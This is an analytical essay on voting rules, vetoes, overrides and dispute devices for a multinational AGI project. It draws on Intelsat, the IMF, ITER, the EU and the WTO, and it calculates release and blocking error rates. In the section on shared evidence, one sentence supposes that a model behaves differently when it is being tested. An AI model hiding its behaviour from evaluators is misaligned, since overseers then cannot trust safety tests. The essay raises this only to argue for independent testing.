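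The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the United States at 40% of the votes, regardless of usage. Forethought's overview adds that the board could settle a substantive matter with two-thirds of the votes or with the support of all but three of its members. The United States could no longer block such a decision without at least three allies on the board. The chair decided which matters were substantive, but a two-thirds majority could overrule the chair. The draft treaty for AGI has no comparable procedure for deciding which questions are major.

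At the IMF, votes depend mostly on a formula for the size and openness of each member's economy. Certain financial decisions need 70% of the votes, while amendments and changes to members' stakes need 85%. Only the United States has more than 15% of the votes, so it is the only member that can block amendments and stake changes alone. Because votes depend on stakes, it can also block changes to the vote shares that give it this veto. Developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes, and the 85% requirement has blocked changes. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could protect its veto in the same way, because amending the treaty is a major decision.

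CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each of its 23 member states one vote, regardless of how much the state contributes. This choice was controversial, and outside observers had pushed for weighted votes. CERN aims for consensus but normally decides by majority, so a large contributor has no veto over ordinary decisions.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, combines weighted votes with unanimity. The European Union has 45.6% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. If decisions needed only a simple majority, the EU could win with any one partner, while the other six could win without it only if they all agreed. The EU would then have about 84% of the voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index. But the budget, the choice of Director-General, cost sharing, new members and amendments all require unanimity, so each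 of the seven members has an equal share of the power over those decisions, about 14%.

| Organisation | Votes | Rule for important decisions | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | By usage, US at least 50.5% | US plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | US |
| Intelsat board, from 1973 | By usage, US at most 40% | Two-thirds of votes, or all but three members | Nobody |
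| IMF | By economic formula | 85% for amendments and stakes | US |
| CERN | One per state | Usually a majority | Nobody |
| ITER | By contribution, EU 45.6% | Unanimity on many matters | Every member |

The Council of the European Union uses a two-part voting test similar to Forethought's. A proposal from the European Commission needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must vote against a proposal to block it on population grounds, so that the three largest cannot block it together. Under Forethought's plan, four founders can also block a decision, but the largest member can do so alone.

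### Plans that leave the rule open

Other proposals for shared AI projects set out general goals for governance without specifying who would win a disputed vote. In the blueprint that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, Abecassis and colleagues call for oversight by member states, autonomy for appointed leaders, and quick decisions without the long search for consensus that slowed some earlier projects. However, they leave the founders to choose the voting rule and don't specify which decisions the leaders could take on their own, so "oversight" might mean anything from an annual report to a veto over every deployment.

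*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public AI company that would bring together national laboratories and firms from middle powers. The company would start with four laboratories rather than 20 and leave managers free to make commercial decisions. It could be a merger like Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation or, most likely, a structure designed for the purpose.

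In a merger, one management could overrule a national laboratory, while a federation would leave each laboratory with substantial autonomy. Tan and colleagues also reject permanent national quotas for contributions, because they fear that governments would favour their own companies. Without such quotas, each country's share of the work could change, and if votes depended on contributions, as at ITER, their weights would have to change too. A country whose share was shrinking would then have good reason to ask for a veto over changes to the weights.

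In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. States such as the United States and China might champion it, and members would share the benefits. They give no voting rule and set aside political feasibility. By default, the consortium would stop building if it could not prove its systems safe, so anyone whose agreement was necessary for that finding would hold a veto over further development. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis don't specify who that would be.

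A later account of the same idea, *Taking control* (2023), would allow innovation once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it is safe and beneficial. It does not specify which leaders must agree or what happens if the experts disagree with them. With both China and the United States in the project, negotiators would probably take up these questions first.

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes a $500 billion project without the United States. The most likely first members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Other countries could contribute money in return for access to the models but would not get full voting rights, because Leicht wants to keep decisions manageable. The essay does not propose a voting rule for the members. If the EU, Canada and Australia weighted their votes by the size of their economies, the EU would have a larger majority than the United States has in Forethought's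 plan.

### The case for and against an American majority

Forethought argues for giving the United States 52% of the votes mainly on grounds of feasibility. The United States leads in AI and could go ahead alone or leave the work to its companies, and its allies would then have no votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project can deliver most of its benefits even if other countries influence only a few decisions. On this view, an ally should compare its small share with what it would have outside the project.

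There is some evidence that governments accept weighted voting, even when their own share is small. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes. According to Forethought's overview, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. A bank may be a poor guide to AI projects, though, because a member that dislikes its loans risks little more than its investment.

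The other argument for letting one country settle ordinary questions alone is speed. It doesn't have to assemble a majority for each decision, which matters if competitors are close behind. The same overview cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, in which delegates rated organisations with consensus rules lower at solving problems. Those ratings are opinions, and organisations may adopt consensus rules because their problems are already difficult.

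The legitimacy objection is that most of humanity would have almost no say. Population affects the distribution of only 5% of the equity. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1% of the equity from the reserved pool, possibly without votes, although it could buy more. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of Forethought's plan, concedes in a footnote that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but says it may be the best feasible option. Another footnote reports growing doubts about whether an international AGI project is desirable at all.

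Under weighted voting, weak states may be less willing to carry out decisions they could not influence. Forethought's overview lists lower compliance as a weakness of the system, along with a greater risk that powerful members exploit the others. Both problems matter in a project that asks every member to stop training its own frontier models.

A second objection is that the checks on the United States are too weak. They apply only to major decisions, and half of the computing power would be on American soil. The divided weights and kill switches in Forethought's plan would help enforce the votes, but the author suspects that the United States would refuse the switches.

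In an essay written after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Leicht doubts that allies can rely on American frontier AI at all. Leicht argues that the order was issued because of domestic cybersecurity concerns, with little thought for allies. If the joint project treated a similar order as an ordinary decision, the other founders' votes could not prevent it.

The allies might get better terms than they did in 1964. The United States then had a large lead in satellite communications, and the Europeans had concluded that they could not build a rival system. Today the United States relies on ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Forethought's history of Intelsat acknowledges that this gives the allies more bargaining power but warns that more evenly matched partners may take longer to agree. It also points out that a small share of an AGI project could be worth so much that allies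 would accept unfavourable terms.

The comparison with Intelsat is least reassuring on timing. The Europeans accepted American control at first partly because the agreements promised a renegotiation, and they expected to have caught up technologically by then. They got better terms after nine years. Forethought's draft treaty is also temporary, but its permanent replacement could come as late as 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever is sooner. By then, the project might already have released the weights of its most important models, and the American lead might have grown. A cap on American votes would help the allies more if it took effect before AGI arrived.

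## Which mistakes a veto prevents and which it causes

Voting power measures whose vote changes a result, not whether the result is good. The partners in the bargaining examples wanted different things, but partners with the same aims can also disagree about whether a model is safe, because test results are ambiguous and experts misread them. A veto makes such partners less likely to release a harmful model and more likely to block a safe one.

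### Error rates for five partners

Suppose each of n partners approves a model with probability p, independently of the others. Under a k-of-n rule, the chance that the project approves the model is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j partners out of n. The formula adds up the chances that exactly k partners approve, exactly k + 1, and so on up to all n. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, build their theory of committees on it. The arithmetic is the same whether the partners raise their hands or chips wait for k cryptographic signatures.

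If five partners each independently misjudge a model with probability 0.2, the probability p that a partner approves is 0.2 for a harmful model and 0.8 for a safe one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that exactly three partners approve a harmful model is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.051, and the chance that four or five do is 0.007, so the project approves it with probability 0.058. A project that requires k approvals wrongly blocks a safe model if fewer than k partners approve it.

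| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.672 | 0.0003 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.263 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.007 | 0.263 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0003 | 0.672 |

A unanimity rule gives each of the five partners a veto. It almost never lets a harmful model through, but it also blocks about two-thirds of the safe ones. Each partner wrongly rejects only 20% of safe models, but the chance that all five approve a given safe model is 0.8⁵, or about a third.

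### The unilateralist's curse

The top row of the table describes a project in which every partner has a copy of the model weights and can publish them alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem this creates in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every agent wants what is best for all, and none is biased towards acting. Each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic agent therefore determines whether the action happens, and that agent's estimate tends to lie further above the true value as the number of agents grows.

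Suppose an action's true value is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has about a 16% chance of acting by mistake. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one person to introduce the rabbits, which destroyed large areas of farmland.

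When everyone has a veto, the problem reverses and the most pessimistic estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and show that the same model describes it with the sign changed. Their main example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest but mistaken view of the common good.

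An agent who understands the problem can correct for it by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else disagrees. If true values average zero and vary as much as the errors do, each of two agents should act alone only when its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. By symmetry, one of four veto holders should refuse only if its estimate is below −1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse affects only agents who ignore their own fallibility. But it is hard to imagine a government forgoing a veto on these grounds, because a minister would have to justify approving a model that the country's own experts had found slightly dangerous.

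Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can do such calculations in practice and suggest simpler remedies, including a majority vote. In their five-agent simulations, majority voting did almost as well as agents who knew the true value. The middle estimate decides the vote, so one very wrong estimate can't determine the outcome on its own.

They warn, however, that the parties able to take an action, and so to vote on it, may be those who liked the idea enough to develop the ability. A state that considers frontier AI too dangerous to build will probably not join a project to build it, so a majority vote among the partners may reflect only the views of optimists. This is an argument for requiring more than a simple majority, or for giving some votes to outsiders.

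Another objection is that lone actors have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this view, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's peers with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also concede that the curse may have done some good in the past, when strong pressure to conform held people back. Neither these replies nor a collection of famous cases can establish how often lone actors are right.

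### What each mistake costs

A 3-of-5 rule makes the two mistakes equally likely, which is ideal only if they also matter equally. Sah and Stiglitz combine the stakes into one number, β:

β = (share of models that are harmful × loss from releasing one) ÷ (share that are safe × gain from releasing one).

With five partners and an error rate of 0.2, the best rule is 3-of-5 when β is between 0.25 and 4, 4-of-5 when β is between 4 and 64, and unanimity when β is above 64. If one model in ten is harmful, β passes 64 when the damage from releasing a harmful model is more than 576 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. Many people would claim such a ratio for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, but few would for a better translation tool.

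The best threshold rises as partners join, but by less than one vote per added partner. It rises by about one vote for every two added partners when partners are as likely to reject a safe model as to approve a harmful one. If β is 10 and the project grows from five partners to nine, the number of founders in Forethought's plan, the best rule changes from 4-of-5 to 6-of-9. Both mistakes then become rarer. The project releases 0.3% of harmful models instead of 0.7%, and blocks 9% of safe ones instead of 26%. Requiring all nine partners to agree would block 87% of safe models, and would be justified only if β exceeded 16,000.

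Review also takes time and staff, and the order of review affects how much. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, reviewers look at a project one after another, and the first refusal ends it. In a polyarchy, the first approval is enough. Five partners in a hierarchy make the same decisions as a committee that needs unanimity, but with fewer reviews on average. At an error rate of 0.2, they average 1.2 reviews for a harmful model and 3.4 for a safe one, while a committee always needs five. But five reviews in sequence take longer than five at once.

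Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, concluded that the conditions under which polyarchies outperform hierarchies seemed more plausible than the reverse. They studied economic projects, where a bad choice often loses no more than the money invested. Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable guide to decisions about new products built on a model already in service, but a poor guide to decisions about publishing weights.

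### Starting and stopping

β depends heavily on whether the partners can undo a decision. If they can withdraw a harmful model after a week, the loss is a week's damage, whereas published weights stay in circulation. A refusal is usually easier to reverse, because the partners can approve next month a model they blocked today. The cost is then a month's delay, unless a competitor has taken the market in the meantime.

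Allowing resubmission also helps harmful models. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a harmful model has a 6% chance of approval at each review. If its developer submits it five times and the partners judge it afresh each time, it has a 26% chance of eventually passing. A project that allows resubmission therefore needs to ask for new evidence, or its rule will in effect be weaker than the one in its contract.

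Shutting down a running model calls for a different threshold from launching one. A mistaken shutdown interrupts a service that hospitals or power companies might depend on, but a mistaken failure to shut down may let serious harm continue, so there is a case for letting any one partner stop the model. However, the partners watch a running model continuously, so the risk of a false shutdown accumulates. If each of five partners has a 1% chance of wrongly calling for a shutdown in any month, a safe model has a 45% chance of at least one false shutdown within a year. Requiring two partners to call for it in the same month cuts this to about 1%.

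### Shared evidence

All these figures are correct only if the partners make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Partners in an AI project may rely on the same safety tests, run by the same laboratory, on a model that can behave differently when it is being tested.

Suppose the laboratory's report misleads all five partners one time in ten, and the rest of the time each partner independently has a one-in-nine chance of misjudging. Each partner still errs 20% of the time, but the group's results are very different.

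| Rule | Harmful models released, independent errors | Harmful models released, shared report | Safe models blocked, shared report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 50% |

Unanimity now lets through almost as many harmful models as a majority vote does, and it still blocks half of the safe ones. Because all five vetoes are based on the same report, they add little protection beyond the report itself. The partners would gain more from a second laboratory with its own methods than from a stricter voting rule.

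Pressure can have the same effect as shared evidence. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts where someone may control the judges, for instance through bribery or threats. Honest judges seldom all agree, so a unanimous verdict may be the least trustworthy kind. Its historical example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rules required acquittal when every judge voted to convict. In an AI project, five approvals may reflect only one judgement if the host state can put pressure on every other partner, though the project would hardly want to reject a model because everyone approved it.

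### Voting against one's own evidence

The partners may also have reason to vote against what their own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed how this can happen in juries that need unanimity to convict. A juror who has seen evidence of innocence can change the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. If they do, they have presumably seen evidence of guilt, and this juror is probably mistaken, which is a reason to vote guilty too. If all the jurors think this way, a unanimity rule can convict more innocent people than a majority vote would, and adding jurors can further increase wrongful convictions.

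The five-partner project has the same structure, with release in place of conviction. Suppose half of all models are harmful, both mistakes are equally bad, and errors are again independent. In equilibrium, a partner whose own evidence is unfavourable still approves release 56% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Harmful models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, votes follow evidence | 0.03% | 67% |
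| Unanimity, strategic votes | 11% | 37% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

With strategic votes, unanimity does worse than a simple majority on both counts. With nine partners, it releases 13% of harmful models.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. They varied whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, whereas the theory predicts more.

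The likely reason is that people do not calculate perfectly. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain their results from votes held without discussion by assuming that voters usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one. A single unexpected vote for innocence prevents a conviction under unanimity, whereas a majority can still convict. The experiment supports the worry that veto holders hide their doubts, but it gives no reason to think that requiring unanimity would lead groups to release harmful models more often than majority voting would.

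Governments also differ from jurors in ways that may reduce strategic voting. They can exchange test results before they vote, and a government that approved a model against its own experts' advice might later have to answer for it. A project could also let each partner vote for release, vote against it, or veto it. A partner with mild doubts could then vote against release, leave the result to the majority, and keep its veto for strong evidence of harm.

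### Vetoes at specific decision points

The most detailed recent case for vetoes in AI is *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which concerns military and surveillance uses of university research. It argues that ethics reviews identify many risks but give nobody the authority to act on them. Responsibility is spread along a chain of researchers, universities and buyers, and an institution that refuses military money falls behind one that accepts it. The paper proposes a binding veto at four points: accepting a grant, licensing a technology, deploying it and releasing it in a public repository.

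The design includes safeguards against overuse of the veto. A veto must be based on a documented risk from a list written in advance, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers can appeal, and the committee reconsiders every veto each year. For grants, the committee has 30 days to decide, and the default is permission.

In the sample charter, five of the committee's eight members must vote to block, which makes blocking much harder than if each member had a veto. If every member errs independently with probability 0.2, the committee wrongly blocks 1% of safe uses and misses 5.6% of harmful ones. Blocking becomes more common in a hierarchy, where a project must pass several committees. A safe project that faced four such committees would have a 4% chance of being wrongly blocked. If each of the four decisions instead required five partners to approve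 unanimously, only about 1% of safe projects would get through.

The charter does not fully match the paper's aims, however. Communities that suffer from military AI are supposed to be able to block projects, but they get only two of the eight seats, so they would need three allies to reach the required five votes. Because permission is the default, the charter also favours anyone who can keep the committee from reaching five votes within 30 days. Project members worried about irreversible harm would want the release of weights to be refused by default.

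The paper's mathematical model cannot show whether these vetoes would do more good than harm. It assumes that a veto makes responsibility fully enforceable and produces whatever level of restraint the rules require. It also counts only the harm from military use, so wrongly blocking a safe project counts as no loss. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, it sets the gain from releasing a safe AI model to zero, which makes β infinite and the strictest rule automatically the best.

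The paper answers the objection that vetoes would slow innovation. It puts the delay at 30 to 60 days, in research that takes years, and points out that most research would never come before a committee. It adds that the world accepted slower progress in nuclear energy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But these replies are mostly about delay, and a wrongful veto can last much longer. If a committee blocks a navigation system because an army might use it, rescue teams may have to do without it too. The annual review limits this harm only if the committee learns something new, which is difficult when nobody has been allowed to use the system.

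The case for a veto is strongest at the release of weights, because a mistake there is permanent. Yet the paper relies mainly on licence terms and access controls at that stage. It acknowledges that a repository cannot stop people from copying a model and passing it on, so a veto has to come before the upload.

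## Ways to limit, break or override a veto

An annual review, like the one in the ethics charter, is one way to stop a bad veto from lasting, and international organisations and joint ventures have tried many others. These methods work only on vetoes that written rules create. Outvoting State B, for example, would not make it ship chip-making equipment.

### Narrowing a veto

The simplest limit is to restrict the veto to certain matters. In the ministerial councils of the Caribbean Community, under CARICOM's *Article 29*, three-quarters of the member states can normally bind the rest. Unanimity applies only to issues of critical importance to a member's national well-being, and two-thirds of the members must agree that an issue qualifies. This stops a government from vetoing minor decisions by calling them vital, but a government with few allies may be unable to veto a decision that is critical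 to it.

Where Article 31 of the EU Treaty allows a majority vote on foreign policy, a government can still prevent the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a compromise. If that fails, a majority can refer the matter to the heads of government, who must decide unanimously. The objecting government has to give reasons, but nobody can overrule it for giving poor ones.

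An AI project could require a partner to name the test result or specific risk behind its refusal, and have a panel check that the evidence exists. That would expose pretexts, but a partner whose evidence comes from spies might have to choose between revealing a source and losing its veto.

A veto can also expire. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country can block a panel on a complaint against it only once. On 24 November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, Brazil included, agrees to stop it.

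Suppose Firm C proposes one month of testing, Firm B wants eight, and B can delay the launch by two months. B can then get at most three months of testing. C can plan for the delay from the start, but it can also wait the two months without answering B's objection.

Even a short delay may give a partner strong leverage. If a rival model is due in six weeks, a 60-day veto is nearly as effective as a permanent one, and B can charge for lifting it early. Partners can also veto in turn. If nine partners each use a 60-day veto after the previous one expires, they can delay a launch for 540 days. A single time limit for all objections would prevent that.

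### Overrides and abstentions

An override lets the other partners proceed without waiting. Suppose nine partners decide by simple majority, one of them has a veto, and any six can override it. The veto then only raises the number of votes needed from five to six, and its holder needs three allies to block a decision. If an override takes eight votes, the holder needs only one ally. Overrides favour partners in the middle, because both sides will seek their votes. With weighted votes, an override can also favour the largest member, which may need very little help to override everyone else.

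Sometimes a partner objects to a decision, but not strongly enough to block it. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union lets governments abstain with a formal declaration in foreign policy, where most decisions need unanimity. A government that does so need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. These abstentions block the decision only if the governments making them represent at least a third of the member states and a third of the EU's population.

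The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) wants this limit to guide foreign and security policy as a kind of "super-qualified majority". If it were used as a voting rule, opponents could stop a decision only if they had nine of the EU's 27 states and a third of the population. Large states would find blocking harder than under the EU's ordinary majority rule, which lets four states with more than 35% of the population block a decision.

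A member that abstains from a decision can be excluded from later votes on carrying it out. In May 2024, Hungary abstained on a decision to spend profits from frozen Russian assets on support for Ukraine. The next month, a committee of member states voted to give the first instalment to the Ukrainian armed forces, and found that Hungary could not take part because it had abstained earlier. Hungary sued, but according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026), the court dismissed the case because it has no jurisdiction over political or strategic choices in foreign policy.

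A government that expects to lose its vote on later decisions if it abstains has a reason to vote no instead, so an AI agreement should specify which later votes an abstaining partner keeps. Abstention suits decisions that a partner can stay out of. For instance, B could keep a model off its own market while A and C deploy it elsewhere. But abstaining doesn't protect a partner that fears publication of a model's weights, because copies will reach its territory anyway.

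A partner can also lose its vote on decisions about its own conduct. Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a government accused of breaching the EU's values does not vote on the accusation. Without such a rule, a partner that secretly copied the model's weights could veto its own suspension.

A rule that excludes an accused partner from voting is weaker when two partners are accused, because they can protect each other. Hungary, for example, needed only one ally to keep its voting rights in a procedure that began in 2018 (Kreilinger, 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). Partners might also accuse another partner just to exclude it from a vote. In a three-partner project, two partners could take control from the third this way, so an outsider should decide whether an accusation is serious enough to justify exclusion.

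### Reversing the default at the WTO

Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. The European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that this might seem "illogical" (Lamp, 2025, *Arrested norm development*). When the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, its founders reversed the default, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it.

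Any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can still block appointments to its Appellate Body, which has seven seats and hears appeals against dispute rulings. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017, and since December 2019 the body has had too few filled seats to hear new appeals. In November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling the seats, but the proposal failed for the 102nd time.

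A country that loses a World Trade Organization case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. This in effect restores the veto that losing countries used to have. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States made such an appeal in February 2026 in a dispute over its tax credits. Some members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration instead, but this agreement does not bind other members.

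The United States complains that the Appellate Body created obligations that members never accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Whether or not the complaint is right, members had no easy remedy, because rulings took effect almost automatically while changing the rules needed broad agreement. Lamp describes how members largely failed to negotiate new rules while the dispute system stayed extremely active, which provoked a backlash.

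A safety panel in an AI project could lose support in the same way if its rulings stood by default and the partners could not correct the rules it applied. Its appointments would also need protection, for example by keeping members in office until the partners agree on successors.

### Reversing the default in the EU

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets, now worth about €210 billion. All 27 governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so any one could have ended it by refusing. In December 2025 the governments banned transfers of the assets for as long as the threat to the EU's economy lasts. They did this under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a clause for economic emergencies that requires only a qualified majority.

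| | Renewal every six months | Article 122 ban |
|---|---|---|
| If the governments do nothing | The freeze ends | The freeze continues |
| Keeping the freeze takes | All 27 governments | No decision |
| Ending the freeze takes | One government's refusal | A Commission proposal and a qualified majority |

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the freeze ends when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission must review the freeze every year, starting by 31 December 2026. But to wind it down, the governments must amend the regulation, and only the Commission can propose the amendment. A single government that wants to end the freeze can therefore no longer use a veto to do so, while the Commission, or a large enough minority of governments, can now block any move to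 end it.

Critics regard the ban as foreign policy presented as economic policy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that it exceeds the powers the member states gave the EU. Russia's central bank is challenging the ban in court, arguing in part that the vote should have been unanimous (O'Kane, 2026, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*). The case was still pending in October 2026, when the court let 12 member states join on the Council's side, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026).

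Kreilinger warns that Hungary might retaliate by vetoing decisions that still require unanimity. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly stated for the record that the ban should not become a precedent. The European Parliament had no vote, and only nine days passed between the proposal and its adoption.

If an AI treaty had an emergency clause, the security of every veto in it would depend on how the treaty defined an emergency. Rules built into chips also require a choice of default, since they can either lapse or stay in force when the partners cannot agree to renew them.

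### Arbitrators and expert panels

Partners can also hand a dispute to an outsider, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they agreed in 2025 that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Such a panel is useful when the partners disagree about facts, such as whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, but it has no special authority on how much risk is worth taking.

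An arbitrator can settle that kind of question, but may be tempted to split the difference. If so, C has reason to demand no testing and B has reason to demand 16 months. Under final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for some salaries, each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them, so an extreme figure is likely to lose.

The two offers still differ, as Farber (1980) showed in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*. Suppose B and C expect the arbitrator to favour about five months, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of one month. In the simplest version of the theory, C offers 3.7 months and B offers 6.3. The offers move further apart as the arbitrator becomes less predictable.

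Referral favours whoever influences the choice of arbitrator. A partner that prefers no ruling can also refuse to appoint an arbitrator, much as the United States has blocked appointments at the WTO. The UN's standard rules for commercial arbitration guard against this by letting the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague designate someone to make the appointment. The agreement must also give the arbitrator jurisdiction over the question, or a partner may get no ruling, as happened to Hungary.

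### Buying each other out

Partners who cannot agree may be better off separating. Many joint ventures have a buy-sell clause, also known as a Texas shootout. One partner names a price for a half share, and the other must either sell its own half or buy the first partner's half at that price.

Suppose Firms C and D each own half of an AI project. The whole project would be worth $12 billion to C and $8 billion to D. C names a price of $5 billion for a half. Buying C's half would leave D with $3 billion in value after paying, so D sells its own half for $5 billion. C is left with $7 billion in value after paying. Both do better than if they had kept their halves, which were worth $6 billion to C and $4 billion to D. If C had named $3 billion, D would have bought C's half instead.

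However, C may not know D's valuation. If C thinks any value from zero to $20 billion is equally likely, C's best price is $5.5 billion. If D's valuation is $11.5 billion, D would then buy, even though the project is worth more to C.

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) asks whether any procedure can always give the project to the partner that values it most, without outside money and without any partner expecting to lose by taking part. The paper assumes that each partner knows only its own valuation, and that the valuations are independent draws from the same distribution.

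Their theorem is that such a procedure exists if ownership is close enough to equal, but not if one partner owns nearly everything. A partner with about half the project might end up as either buyer or seller, so it gains less from misstating its valuation. A partner that owns almost all of it will probably exaggerate what it is worth. If valuations are uniformly distributed from zero upwards, n partners with ownership shares rᵢ can part efficiently when

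Σ rᵢ^(n/(n − 1)) ≤ n/(n + 1), summed over all n partners.

With two partners, each must own at least 21% to qualify. Three partners with 52%, 24% and 24% also qualify, since the sum in the theorem's condition is 0.61 and the limit is 0.75. The theorem uses a form of auction, though, and an ordinary buy-sell clause can still give the project to the wrong partner.

Partners rarely trigger such clauses. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) attributes this to unequal information. Suppose the project is equally likely to be worth $20 billion or $8 billion to whoever owns it. C trained the model and knows the true value, but D is an investor and does not. If D names a price of $7 billion, C buys when the project is worth $20 billion and sells when it is worth $8 billion. D receives $7 billion in the first case, but in the second pays $7 billion for a project worth $8 billion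 and is left with a net $1 billion.

D receives $4 billion on average, and no other price gives D more. Half of the project is worth $7 billion on average, so D should trigger the clause only if the deadlock is destroying more than about 43% of the value. In the model of Brooks and colleagues, partners avoid buy-sell offers and instead make simple offers to buy or to sell, which sometimes fail. The group's laboratory experiments supported this prediction.

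A rich partner can also abuse the clause. If D can raise only $3 billion, C can name a price slightly above that and force D to sell its half for much less than it is worth.

### Which devices suit AI decisions

Buy-sell clauses seem poorly suited to safety disputes. They tend to give the project to the partner that values it most, which may well be the partner that worries least about its dangers. The value of a new model is also hard to judge, and the developer usually knows more about it than the investors do. Brooks and colleagues expect partners to avoid buy-sell clauses under these conditions.

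A partner that buys out another also cannot be sure of getting sole control of the model, because the seller may secretly keep a copy of the weights and the seller's researchers will remember how they trained the model. The buyer will therefore pay less. A host state that sells its equity still keeps its power to make laws for the data centres. These problems make buy-outs more useful to two firms arguing over a commercial product than to states arguing over a dangerous capability.

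A short delaying veto works better for deploying a model as a service, because the partners can withdraw the model later and can use the delay to give it to a few testers and collect evidence. If the dispute is about a test result, an expert panel can settle it within the same period. The agreement also has to set a default in case the panel misses its deadline. Waiting is safer for a new and possibly dangerous model, but for one that hospitals already use, it may be better to restrict access to existing users.

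These devices are much less suitable for decisions about publishing the weights. A delaying veto only postpones publication, and a reversed default could release the weights because the partners failed to act. An override has the same weakness as letting developers resubmit a rejected model, because supporters of publication can keep trying. With a 5% chance of success at each quarterly vote, they would have a 64% chance of winning at least once within five years.

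### The case for absolute vetoes

The main argument for leaving a veto over publication absolute is that publishing a model's weights is permanent, while a partner that refuses today can still agree next year. Refusal also does limited harm, because the partners can offer the model as a service in the meantime. Most users would still have access, though the partners would lose some benefits, such as letting outside researchers study and adapt the weights.

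Another argument for an absolute veto is that some governments won't join without a firm guarantee. A state might accept being outvoted on prices or release dates but not on the use of the shared model against its own citizens. If two-thirds of the partners can remove the guarantee, the state has to trust its partners' current and future governments. An absolute veto would also have to cover changes to the veto itself, or the other partners could abolish it and then do what it was meant to prevent.

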